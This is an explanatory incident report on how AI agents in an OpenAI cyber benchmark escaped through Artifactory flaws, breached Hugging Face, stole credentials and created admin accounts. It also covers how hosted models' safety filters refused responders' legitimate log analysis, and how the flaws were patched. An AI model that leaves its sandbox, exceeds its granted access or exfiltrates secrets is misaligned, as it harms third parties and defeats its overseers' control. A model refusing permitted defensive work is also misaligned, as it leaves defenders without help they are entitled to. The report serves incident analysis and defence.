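Hugging Face published its public notice on 16 July, three days after it cut off access. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It described the intruder as an autonomous system, apparently built on software for security research, that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The notice didn't include technical indicators such as the server and account names found in the investigation, which other companies could have looked for in their own logs.

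### What the agents reached

The damage was greater than that first notice suggested. Hugging Face was still assessing it on 16 July, and OpenAI later added details from its own records.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Later findings by both companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines** | A worker that processes datasets, then several internal clusters | Agents ran commands on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator access to clusters |
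| **Customer data** | Assessment still under way | Agents accessed five datasets and some records of searches |
| **Source code** | No mention of private repositories | Agents downloaded four private repositories |
| **Credentials** | "Several" | Agents took credentials for cloud services, databases, the company's private network, its code and staff messaging, plus dozens of keys for outside services |
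| **Public models and datasets** | No evidence of tampering | No evidence of tampering |

The five datasets matter mainly because of what the agents were looking for. Their names and files suggest they held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face described these datasets as the only customer content the intruder accessed, in the summary quoted by Schneier on Security. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) instead counts three partial CyberGym datasets, citing a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Hugging Face's figure is probably more reliable, because the company had the access logs for its own platform.

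The agents had far more access than they needed to copy the five datasets. A stolen credential gave them administrator rights across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. According to noze, this worked because of an old configuration mistake in which Hugging Face gave a shared account much more power than it needed. The agents also joined the company's private network, where they could reach 181 devices.

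The agents got permission to change Hugging Face's source code. They altered a private repository, proposed a change and triggered the automated process that tests new code, which then contacted the outside network for them. The worst outcome would have been a secret change to software that other people download. OpenAI reported that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted, with nothing merged into the main code or released. Hugging Face found that its published packages matched the versions it expected.

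The agents also stored encrypted copies of Hugging Face's stolen secrets on public pages for other agents to download, and posted a stolen private CyberGym archive there in five encrypted pieces. Encryption reduced the risk that a stranger could use any of this material, but Hugging Face couldn't treat the leak as confined to OpenAI's machines, so it had another reason to replace more credentials than those it could prove the intruder had used.

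### How the companies made the connection

OpenAI says its customer query of 17 July was the companies' first contact about the break-in. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Satter and colleagues that the companies first discussed the break-in on or around 20 July. Both dates can be correct if Wolf and the others meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility for it.

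At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving the accounts that ran Artifactory. Investigators connected the requests to an ExploitGym test and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. OpenAI did not yet have a reason to link the activity to Hugging Face.

A routine request to cancel credentials revealed the link between the two investigations. While tracing what the agents had done, investigators found that they had been storing files in somebody's account with an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them in response to its own break-in, and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization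 1 account.

The two credentials showed that both companies were dealing with the same stolen secrets, since there was almost no chance that such long strings of characters would match by coincidence. But this didn't prove there was a single intruder, because two people can steal the same password, and the agents themselves had collected credentials that strangers had left exposed online. OpenAI therefore concluded only that the companies might be investigating the same incident.

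The server name connected the attack to OpenAI because it belonged to an internal server that an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to mention. The name would still have been weak evidence by itself. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its servers could have had an innocent reason to contact the platform, and a careful attacker could have planted the name to mislead investigators.

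The storage account was a useful third match because it linked the two companies' evidence through a service that neither ran. Its login had leaked publicly, so other people could have used it. But OpenAI knew that its agents had kept stolen material there from 9 to 13 July, the same days as the attack Hugging Face had reconstructed.

Together, the three matches were much stronger evidence than any one alone, because no single innocent explanation covers them all. For the overlap to be a coincidence, another attacker would have had to use the same credentials and the same storage account, and leave the name of OpenAI's internal server in the evidence. OpenAI could now search its records for the attack on Hugging Face, and by the next day it was confident enough to announce that its models were responsible. It then contributed to the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July,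 *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### What faster sharing would have changed

OpenAI's message of 17 July gave the two companies a chance to find the connection three days earlier. If Hugging Face had found the server name by then, which is unclear, and had sent it to OpenAI, someone there could have recognised it almost immediately. Hugging Face had good reasons to be careful about sharing evidence, since it didn't know who the attacker was and had thousands of customers who might ask the same question.

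OpenAI could perhaps have become suspicious without any new evidence. Hugging Face had just described an autonomous intruder that seemed to use security-research software and a swarm of sandboxes. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over a server. The description could also have fitted other developers or criminals, but checking the recent ExploitGym runs would have taken OpenAI very little effort. The employees who wrote to Hugging Face may have known nothing about the earlier incident.

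If OpenAI had investigated three days earlier, on 17 July, it could have replaced a stolen key before agents used it in a serious breach of its own systems on 19 July. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key, which let them create administrator logins for Artifactory, and left a copy on the server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the copy and used it to become administrators again. An earlier investigation would not have saved Hugging Face's data, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on 13 July.

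Agents had also taken control of the machine running Artifactory and moved through the systems connected to it. After the alert but before OpenAI began trying to stop the runs, the agents read 956 secrets from its central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had sent the alert. OpenAI then had to rebuild much of the research environment.

A warning would have had to arrive before 11 July to protect Hugging Face. The last good chance came at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, when an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. About 19 hours later, the agents uploaded the first file that exposed secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. If OpenAI had been watching the board, it could have stopped its agents and told Hugging Face to cancel the tokens. Hugging Face could also have cancelled them itself if it had found them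 first, since they were on its own platform. Cancelling the tokens would at least have delayed the agents, though they might have found others.

### OpenAI shuts down the models

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had been using to send messages, and shut down six containers that the agents had started on OpenAI's machines. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and initially denied its research jobs any outbound network access. It cut the jobs off from Artifactory and then removed the server from their environment. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike to help with the investigation.

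After stopping the test, OpenAI was still using the research model behind most of the attack, and related models, for other work. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using that family of models and locked away the models' trained parameters. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

The shutdown was slow, given that OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Part of the difficulty was finding everything that was running. On 29 July, OpenAI found another saved version from the same family still in light use and shut that down too.

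## July 2026: hosted models refuse the investigators' requests

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the intrusion with hosted models. It wanted to run analysis agents over the whole log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant sending providers large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the tools that controlled the attack. The providers' safety guardrails blocked these requests. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

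### What Hugging Face reported

The notice of 16 July named no provider, but the technical timeline of 27 July named two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", according to a passage of the timeline quoted in PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. PromptArmor gives the Opus version as Opus 5, which can't be right, because Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, after the first notice. That notice referred to "providers" in the plural, so other companies' models may have refused too.

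"A large part" is milder than the first notice, in which Hugging Face said that using hosted models "did not work". Both can be true, because a model that analyses the harmless entries in a log but refuses the ones with exploit code leaves investigators without an analysis of the actions they most need to understand.

Hugging Face did the whole job with GLM-5.2, using it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The model also deciphered most of the encrypted material, according to the summary that Schneier on Security quoted.

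This account comes only from Hugging Face. The company's notice does not give the number of requests the models refused or how much time it lost, and nobody has published a comparison of different models on the same logs. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using its own open models when the two companies connected, but OpenAI had no part in the earlier attempts. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the story. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The notice was more restrained and described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

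### Why the filters blocked responders

Fable's safety classifiers are separate AI systems that screen each request before the model receives it. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request either went to a weaker model or got no answer. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, named Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity requests, but Opus had its own cyber filters.

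A classifier that processes only text has little chance of telling a responder from an attacker, because an attack command is the same text whether the intruder typed it or an investigator copied it from a log. The relevant differences are who the user works for, who owns the machines, and whether the attack has already happened. A responder can explain these in the request, but an attacker can give the same explanation.

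Explaining one's role or permission may even make a refusal more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models in the study refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 18.9% for incident response and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the student's role or permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest.

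When the researchers removed the mentions of permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the higher rate probably wasn't just because students mentioned permission when asking for riskier things. The researchers suggest that models learn to refuse requests that claim permission because attackers so often make that claim.

These percentages don't apply directly to July 2026, because the study used models from 2024 and measured the models' answers rather than a separate classifier like Fable's. The study also found no refusals for log analysis, which seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience. This is probably because Hugging Face's log was full of exploit code, which made its requests look more like malware analysis.

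The study's warning about agents applies directly to Hugging Face. An agent working through thousands of log entries may skip those that trigger refusals and report that it has finished, whereas a person who gets a refusal can reword the question.

Anthropic had also tightened Fable's filters shortly before the break-in. In June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of the model, after reports that users could get around its cyber guardrails. Anthropic reached an agreement to release it two weeks later, with an extra guardrail that it warned would reject some harmless requests, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Alex Stamos, of the software security company Corridor, blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use in defence. Those restrictions may explain some of Fable's refusals,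 but not Opus's. Fable was unusually strict even before the agreement. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described its filters as almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's.

### What a looser filter would change

A classifier typically scores each request, and the provider chooses the score above which to block it. In an invented example, a provider receives 10,000 requests containing real attack code, 500 from attackers and 9,500 from responders. At a strict threshold, the classifier misses 5% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 40% of the legitimate ones. At a looser threshold, it misses 30% and wrongly blocks 10%. The last column applies the looser threshold to 10,000 requests from vetted accounts, of which only 10 are malicious.

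| Invented figures | Strict, everyone | Looser, everyone | Looser, vetted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious requests received** | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| **Malicious requests answered** | 25 | 150 | 3 |
| **Legitimate requests received** | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| **Legitimate requests blocked** | 3,800 | 950 | 999 |

At the strict threshold, nearly nine in ten blocked requests come from responders, because there are so many more of them. Loosening the filter for everyone lets through 2,850 more legitimate requests and 125 more malicious ones. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm those 125 answers do. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued after the break-in that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without issue. He has a point where an attacker could get an equally good answer from GLM-5.2, but his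 argument is weaker for a hosted model that is much better at hacking than anything an attacker can download.

Vetting avoids most of this trade-off because so few vetted users are attackers that the provider can use a looser threshold, even though the classifier is no better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones. In the example, the looser filter lets through 3 malicious requests from vetted users, fewer than the strict filter lets through from the general public.

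The looser filter still blocks one legitimate request in ten. If Hugging Face had sent its 17,000 events in 170 batches of 100, a filter like this would have refused about 17 batches, compared with 68 at the strict threshold. To make a hosted model reliable for this work, a provider would have to switch off some filters completely for vetted responders.

### What it takes to run the model in-house

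Hugging Face reported that using GLM-5.2 had a second benefit, because neither the attacker data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. Some of those credentials may still have worked, since the team could cancel only the ones it had found. Sending the log to a provider would have put another copy of them on an outside company's servers. Anthropic kept all Fable requests and answers for 30 days, and PromptArmor reports that customers also had to accept human review. The agents had already left encrypted copies of the stolen secrets on public pages, however, and working in-house couldn't undo that leak.

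Running GLM-5.2 takes substantial hardware. The model has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, but the machine normally still needs all of them in memory. At one byte each, they take up about 744 gigabytes. That is too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, but eight 141-gigabyte processors would hold them and leave room for the logs.

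Smaller companies can compress the parameters to half a byte each, about 372 gigabytes in total, usually with some loss of quality. One reader commented under Hugging Face's notice that four "sparks" were enough for forensic work, presumably meaning Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. Four of those have 512 gigabytes of memory combined, so the compressed model would fit, but it would run much more slowly than on a large server.

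The company also needs people who can run the model, and machines that the intruder can't reach. The agents had administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's clusters, so an investigator wouldn't want to run the analysis there.

In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's Talos security group, Bianco (2026) argues that Hugging Face could switch models at short notice only because hosting open-weight models is its business. Most companies could not. That seems right, but Bianco also writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's notice does not say so, and any delay probably came from the refused requests instead.

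Some companies will hesitate to use a Chinese model for security work because they fear a hidden backdoor. Disconnecting the machine from the internet stops the model from sending data out, but it doesn't guarantee that the analysis can be trusted. There were few alternatives of similar quality. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security said the other open models with comparable coding ability were also Chinese (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

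### What would have worked on 13 July

The local model is the only remedy known to have worked, and it worked because Hugging Face already had the machines and staff to run it. The company advised other defenders to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

A vetted Anthropic account would have helped Hugging Face only in part, and only if the company had arranged it earlier. Under the July terms in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications to its Cyber Verification Program within two business days, so a company that applied on Monday 13 July could have expected an answer by Wednesday. Approval did not cover Fable and was unavailable to customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI. Anthropic also warned that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked.

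OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, would probably have been more useful because it explicitly covered malware analysis. But Hugging Face joined only after the break-in. If it had been a member on 13 July, it would have been uploading its evidence to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it, though neither company knew that yet.

An emergency route would suit companies that hadn't prepared at all. A provider could, for example, relax its filters for three days for any company that proved it was under attack. The provider would need reviewers on duty at weekends, when the agents did most of their work at Hugging Face. It would also need a way to confirm who was asking without relying on the company's email or chat, because an intruder may control both. The agents had stolen credentials for Hugging Face's staff messaging, so an attacker in their position might have posed as the victim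 to request relaxed filters. Companies could reduce that risk by registering a phone contact with the provider in advance, which is far less work than maintaining a local model.

A company that plans to rely on a hosted model can check beforehand whether it will refuse requests. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing the model on real malicious files and keeping a local model as a fallback. Bianco suggests tracking how often models refuse a security team's everyday requests. A vetted account needs the same test, because the model may still refuse requests after the account is approved.

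### Access for responders since July

Hugging Face said in its notice that it was sharing its experience with the providers. On 6 October, Anthropic changed its programme in ways that address part of the complaint. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The most widely available, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and both individuals and organisations can apply. It includes recent Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations in the spring. Fable is not listed. Anthropic does not mention the July refusals in its description of the change, so it is unclear whether they influenced it.

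The new terms still favour companies that apply before they need help. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and describes no faster route for a company under attack. On most products, an administrator must then turn on access. Companies must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A rejected applicant must wait a week before reapplying.

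Anthropic still requires data retention, except from organisations that already have an exemption. It has announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Eligible customers will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. This would ease concerns about sending live credentials to a provider, but the system was not yet generally available on 6 October.

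Approval normally covers only work on a company's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. Victims often bring in outside help, as Hugging Face did in July, but a forensic firm without that approval when a client calls can't use its access to analyse the client's logs.

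## July 2026 onwards: patching the flaws

The break-in left three companies with repairs to make. JFrog had to correct Artifactory's code, and OpenAI had to secure its own copy of Artifactory and the network around it. Hugging Face had to stop its dataset service from carrying out instructions in uploaded files, and within days it closed the holes it had identified. JFrog announced its first fixes on 27 July, but they did not cover a flaw that OpenAI's agents had used on 9 July. It published the fix for that flaw on 12 August.

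### Three repairs

| | JFrog's product | OpenAI's installation | Hugging Face's dataset service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who found the flaws** | Mostly OpenAI, after its agents had used some of them | OpenAI, after the outage of 4 July and the alert of 19 July | Hugging Face, while tracing the attack |
| **Who could fix them** | JFrog for the code, then each self-hosted customer for its own copy | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
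| **Interim mitigation** | OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes on its own server; JFrog's July advisories told other customers to upgrade | New server on 6 July, without the shared login and with limits on what agents could request | Network access cut on 13 July |
| **Lasting repair** | Fixed releases, announced from 27 July | Artifactory removed from the research environment and the compromised systems rebuilt, from 20 July | Two code-execution flaws closed and machines rebuilt by 16 July |

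Hugging Face could patch its dataset service alone, because everyone uses the same copy of it. In its notice of 16 July, the company listed two repaired flaws: a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and a template injection, in which the software treated text in a configuration file as instructions. It did not give either flaw a CVE number, which is normal for flaws on a company's own servers.

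Those two repairs may not have been enough. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its agents first got secrets out of the service at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, through a flaw that disclosed files. They didn't run a command there until 16:07. They also found a flaw that exposed part of a machine's memory. Neither flaw clearly matches the code-execution flaws that Hugging Face called the root vulnerability. If Hugging Face had fixed only the code-execution flaws, a malicious dataset could still have exposed live credentials. It may well have fixed the other two, but its notice doesn't mention them.

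OpenAI also had problems unrelated to JFrog. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362, to take over the machine running Artifactory. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also rebuilt the cluster, its database and its storage, and made every research job run inside a small virtual machine. It then used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for more flaws.

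OpenAI also helped JFrog reproduce the Artifactory flaws and validate the patches. It was well placed to help because it had kept the compromised server's storage, which contained traces of what the agents had done. Validating a patch means running the original attack against the corrected version and then trying variations, since a patch can block one malicious request and miss a slightly different one.

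### From compromise to patch

OpenAI's timeline is detailed enough to show where the time went.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become Artifactory administrators, 26 June, 20:15 UTC | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
| OpenAI opens the incident | Rebuilt server goes online, 6 July, 01:16 | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Rebuilt server goes online | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
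| Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI blocks all ExploitGym runs, 20 July | 12 days |
| OpenAI reports the first flaw to JFrog, 6 July | JFrog announces Artifactory 7.161.15, 27 July | 21 days |
| Agents first use the image-cache flaw, 9 July | JFrog publishes a fix, 12 August | 34 days |

Once OpenAI recognised the compromise, it had a safer server running in under six hours. Most of the delay came either before anyone understood the problem or after everyone thought it was over. OpenAI had patched the flaw in use by 6 July and believed this had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed at 12:56 that day, which gave some support to this belief. But the cyber tests that OpenAI resumed on 7 July soon showed that the problem remained.

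JFrog tells a more flattering story. In an update to its blog post on 5 August, JFrog wrote that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" within two days of the first security event. It called that turnaround "the new bar". JFrog didn't say which event it meant, and the claim has problems whichever one it was:

- **26 June, when agents became administrators.** OpenAI didn't notice for nine days, so the claim would be false.
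- **5 July, when OpenAI discovered the compromise.** This is probably what JFrog meant. OpenAI did have protection against the first flaw within two days, though its report describes blocked routes and a removed login, which are mitigations, and doesn't mention a patch from JFrog at that point. Agents then used other unknown flaws in the same server on 9 and 13 July.
- **19 July, when OpenAI got the alert that led to the shutdown.** OpenAI started cutting its research jobs off from Artifactory the next day and then removed it from their environment, so patching the server was no longer the main defence.

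Vendors often call a system fully patched when it has every fix available at the time. JFrog's claim could be true in that sense, even though the system still had several zero-days.

Other customers waited much longer. JFrog warned about makers that take weeks to act on machine-found zero-days, but it published its own notice three weeks after OpenAI's first report.

### Which release fixed which flaw

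In its security advisories, JFrog lists nine CVEs fixed in Artifactory 7.161.15, the main release of 27 July. Three were server-side request forgery flaws, which let a user make the server fetch an address the user couldn't reach directly. The others included a way to write files outside their intended folder, weak permission checks and an unsafe method of reading package data. JFrog rated five of the nine high severity and four medium.

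OpenAI's report describes the flaws its agents used but gives a CVE number for only one of the Artifactory flaws. The matches below come from comparing its descriptions with JFrog's advisories.

| What the agents used | Likely CVE | Fixed in | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in refreshing login tokens, 26 June | CVE-2026-65616 | 7.146.27 | Strong, because the descriptions agree closely |
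| Request forgery, from 26 May | One or more of CVE-2026-65618, CVE-2026-65923, CVE-2026-65924 and CVE-2026-65925 | 7.133.6 for the first, 7.161.15 for the rest | Weak, because only the type of flaw agrees |
| Flaw in storing container images, 9 July | CVE-2026-66384 | 7.161.16 | Certain, because OpenAI gives the number |
| Unsafe reading of package data, 13 July | CVE-2026-65617 | 7.161.15 | Strong, because the descriptions agree closely |

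The release that JFrog presented as its response to the incident therefore didn't fix CVE-2026-66384, the flaw that OpenAI identified by number. A customer who installed 7.161.15 on the day it came out remained exposed to that flaw for another 16 days. OpenAI doesn't say when it reported each flaw, so JFrog may not have known about this one in time. But when JFrog said it had released a fix for all customers, it didn't indicate that more fixes would follow.

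JFrog maintains several generations of Artifactory at once, and on 27 July it released corrected builds for six of them, including 7.133.27. However, it lists 7.146.27 as the only fix for the token flaw, which had given OpenAI's agents administrator privileges, and marks every earlier version as affected. If that listing is taken literally, customers who stayed on the 7.133 branch could still have the flaw after installing the new build.

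JFrog had fixed the token flaw before 27 July, because the fix was in version 7.146.27 and the new build for that branch on that date was 7.146.34. It may have done so within the two days it claims, but its advisory doesn't date 7.146.27. Anyone who could have installed that version before 27 July had no public warning that it was urgent.

### Why fixing one flaw left the way open

Artifactory supports many kinds of package and uses somewhat different code to fetch each kind from the internet. JFrog's advisories from July and August include request-forgery flaws in how Artifactory handles Ansible, Terraform, Cargo, CocoaPods and version-control downloads, as well as a more general one. Patching one of these flaws leaves the others open, and an agent that can send thousands of requests can try them all.

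OpenAI's mitigations of 6 July dealt mainly with how agents had become administrators. Agents could still send requests to the new server, and the server could still reach the internet, so the agents needed only one more flaw anywhere in Artifactory, a large product, to reach the internet themselves. OpenAI closed this route on 20 July by cutting its research jobs off from Artifactory. This also protects against undiscovered flaws, but the jobs then need another way to install software.

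Patching also doesn't invalidate stolen credentials. The signing key that agents stole on 13 July still let agents create administrator logins on 19 July. Other organisations' servers face the same risk. After a later Artifactory flaw, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck advised customers to revoke and reissue every administrator token on any self-hosted server that had run a vulnerable version, according to SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*.

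### Nine flaws, eight credits

JFrog's notice of 27 July confused even specialist reporters. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown flaws. Willison counted eight credited to OpenAI in the release notes, as did BleepingComputer, according to ToolsLib (2026).

The ninth almost certainly came from Oligo Security, which has no connection to the incident. Oligo reported CVE-2026-65922 and another flaw to JFrog on 25 June, according to Mascellino (2026) in *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks*. That leaves eight for OpenAI. For comparison, Oligo waited 32 days for the fix to one flaw and 48 days for JFrog to publish the other.

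It is unclear how many of the flaws the agents actually used. OpenAI's security staff also look for flaws, and JFrog says the two companies had worked together on others before. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI had mentioned one zero-day in the package server, while JFrog wrote of several. JFrog hadn't said which CVEs the agents had exploited, what access they had needed, or whether anyone had used the flaws elsewhere.

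It also had not said which version OpenAI was running. The version affects how much blame JFrog deserves. One of the request-forgery flaws credited to OpenAI's researchers, CVE-2026-65618, was already fixed in 7.133.6, and JFrog had reached 7.133.27 on the same branch by late July. If OpenAI's server ran a version older than 7.133.6, the agents may have begun in May by using a flaw that an upgrade would have removed. If it ran a newer one, JFrog's code had more undiscovered flaws. OpenAI's report calls several of the flaws previously unknown, but doesn't describe the one its agents used in May that way.

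### How much to tell customers

JFrog had a reasonable case for withholding details. Its cloud customers were already safe on 27 July, but self-hosted customers had only just learned that they needed to upgrade. JFrog estimated that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the specialised processors that run AI models). Few attackers could repeat that search, but many could use the flaws if they had instructions to follow.

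Attempts to exploit a later flaw rose sharply once instructions for doing so were public. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329, which could let a stranger with network access become an administrator under the default settings. Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329* counted attempts to exploit it against customers the internet company protects. It recorded none on the first day, fewer than ten a day over the next two, and about 75,000 on 31 August, mostly from security-testing services. After somebody published a working exploit on 1 September, attempts rose to about 171,000 that day and 406,000 the next.

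Secrecy delays attackers by only a few days. On 1 September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* that exploitation had begun within days of JFrog's notice. Attackers can also use the patch itself to find the flaw. Customers take weeks to upgrade, so a maker can't realistically keep a flaw secret until most of them are safe.

Customers want the details to decide what to repair first. According to ToolsLib, JFrog warned in the release notes for 7.161.15 that the flaws could be critical in combination if a server allowed anonymous access, which is off by default. The warning was useful because none of the nine flaws was rated critical on its own. But customers also needed to know whether someone had already used a flaw. If so, upgrading isn't enough, and they should check their servers for unexplained accounts and stolen keys.

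CVE-2026-66384 is the clearest example. JFrog rated it medium, so a busy team would have given it low priority. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it on 27 August to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. OpenAI's agents had used the flaw 49 days before that listing, and the patch had been out for 15 days. CISA gave federal agencies until 10 September to deal with it. The federal government's public entry for the flaw refers to OpenAI's technical report.

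JFrog could have met most of this need without helping attackers much. It could have said which of the CVEs OpenAI's agents had exploited and what access the agents started with, and left out how the attack worked. In August, JFrog moved in this direction with its advisory for CVE-2026-82329, which listed the conditions for an attack and included a workaround for customers who couldn't upgrade immediately, though the advisory itself didn't mention exploitation.

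OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped through a package server, but did not name the product. JFrog confirmed on 27 July that it was Artifactory, and OpenAI first named it publicly the next day, as Fortune reported. Until JFrog's confirmation, customers and most attackers could only guess which product was affected. The delay was sensible if JFrog was still preparing the releases.

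### Artifactory under attack

After publishing 13 Artifactory CVEs on 27 July, JFrog published another 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and the critical one on 28 August. That made 43 in just over a month. Its advisory page lists only nine from the start of 2024 until 27 July.

Outside researchers and JFrog itself probably looked harder after the incident, and some of the CVEs describe flaws that JFrog had fixed in earlier builds, so the 43 CVEs don't mean that Artifactory suddenly got worse. JFrog doesn't say how many of them came from AI. Most of the newer flaws are less serious than the ones that let OpenAI's agents take over a server, and many let a user read package information without permission.

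By September, criminals were attacking three of the 43. The cloud security company Wiz found them installing backdoors on Artifactory servers, which would let them return after an upgrade. One group of attackers combined two flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control, while several others used CVE-2026-82329. Smith (2026), in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, gives Wiz's figures for how many servers were still vulnerable:

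| Flaw | JFrog's notice | Time since notice | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42016 | 27 July | Six weeks | 59% |
| CVE-2026-42018 | 12 August | One month | 62% |
| CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | Two weeks | 49% |

Customers patched the critical flaw faster, but half of the servers were still vulnerable well over a week after attackers began using it. The figures cover only servers that Wiz scans. Because its customers have hired a security company, the average across all servers may be worse.

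The first row understates the problem. Smith treats 27 July as the date of the patch, but JFrog had fixed CVE-2026-42016 in version 7.133.11, many builds before the one it released that day. Most of these servers had therefore probably been out of date for months. Their owners had not installed the fix when it looked like a routine update, and most still did not install it after JFrog explained what it was for.

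Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told Smith that companies rank patches by whether a system faces the internet, when they should also consider how much other software depends on it. A package server is usually on a company's internal network, so patching it looks less urgent than patching a public website. But whoever controls the server can alter the components that go into everything the company builds.

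Some customers can't patch the version they run. JFrog supports each self-hosted branch for 18 months, and support for 7.104 ended on 30 July, three days after the first big batch of fixes. Bissett notes that JFrog didn't say in its advisory for CVE-2026-82329 whether 7.104 or anything older has the flaw. Customers on those versions have to upgrade to a newer branch without knowing whether they are exposed. The oldest branch with a fix, 7.111, loses support on 23 October.

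### Leaked tokens

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, where anyone could have copied them. Each token allowed its holder to publish files as the owner. The exposure had no CVE number and didn't result from a programming mistake, but in practice it was as much of a weakness as a flaw in the code, and Hugging Face was well placed to remove it.

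A platform that issues tokens can give them a recognisable format and search each new public upload for it. When it finds a match, it can check its records and, if the token still works, cancel it and tell the owner. A false alarm does no harm, because a string that isn't a live token has no match in the records. Cancelling a real token may break the owner's programs until they install a replacement, but that is better than leaving it where strangers can use it. The platform also needs to search files uploaded before it began scanning.

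On 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens themselves as a precaution. That helps people who read the notice, but someone who accidentally published a token and forgot about it probably won't read it.

Scanning has limits. Hugging Face can find another company's key in a dataset, but only that company can cancel it, so Hugging Face can at most send a warning. A scan of Hugging Face's uploads also wouldn't have found the login for the outside storage account the agents used, because they got it from an archive of Pastebin-style public text posts. Scanners can't read encrypted files either, and OpenAI's agents encrypted the secrets they published.

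Platforms can also make leaked tokens less useful by having tokens expire after a few months and only allowing them to read files unless the owner asks for more permissions. These measures would not have fully protected Hugging Face in July. The agents used other people's accounts, but anyone with the same malicious file could have opened a new account and uploaded it in a dataset. Repairing the dataset service was therefore more important than cancelling the tokens, though cancelling them would have protected the 14 owners and slowed the agents down.

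### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

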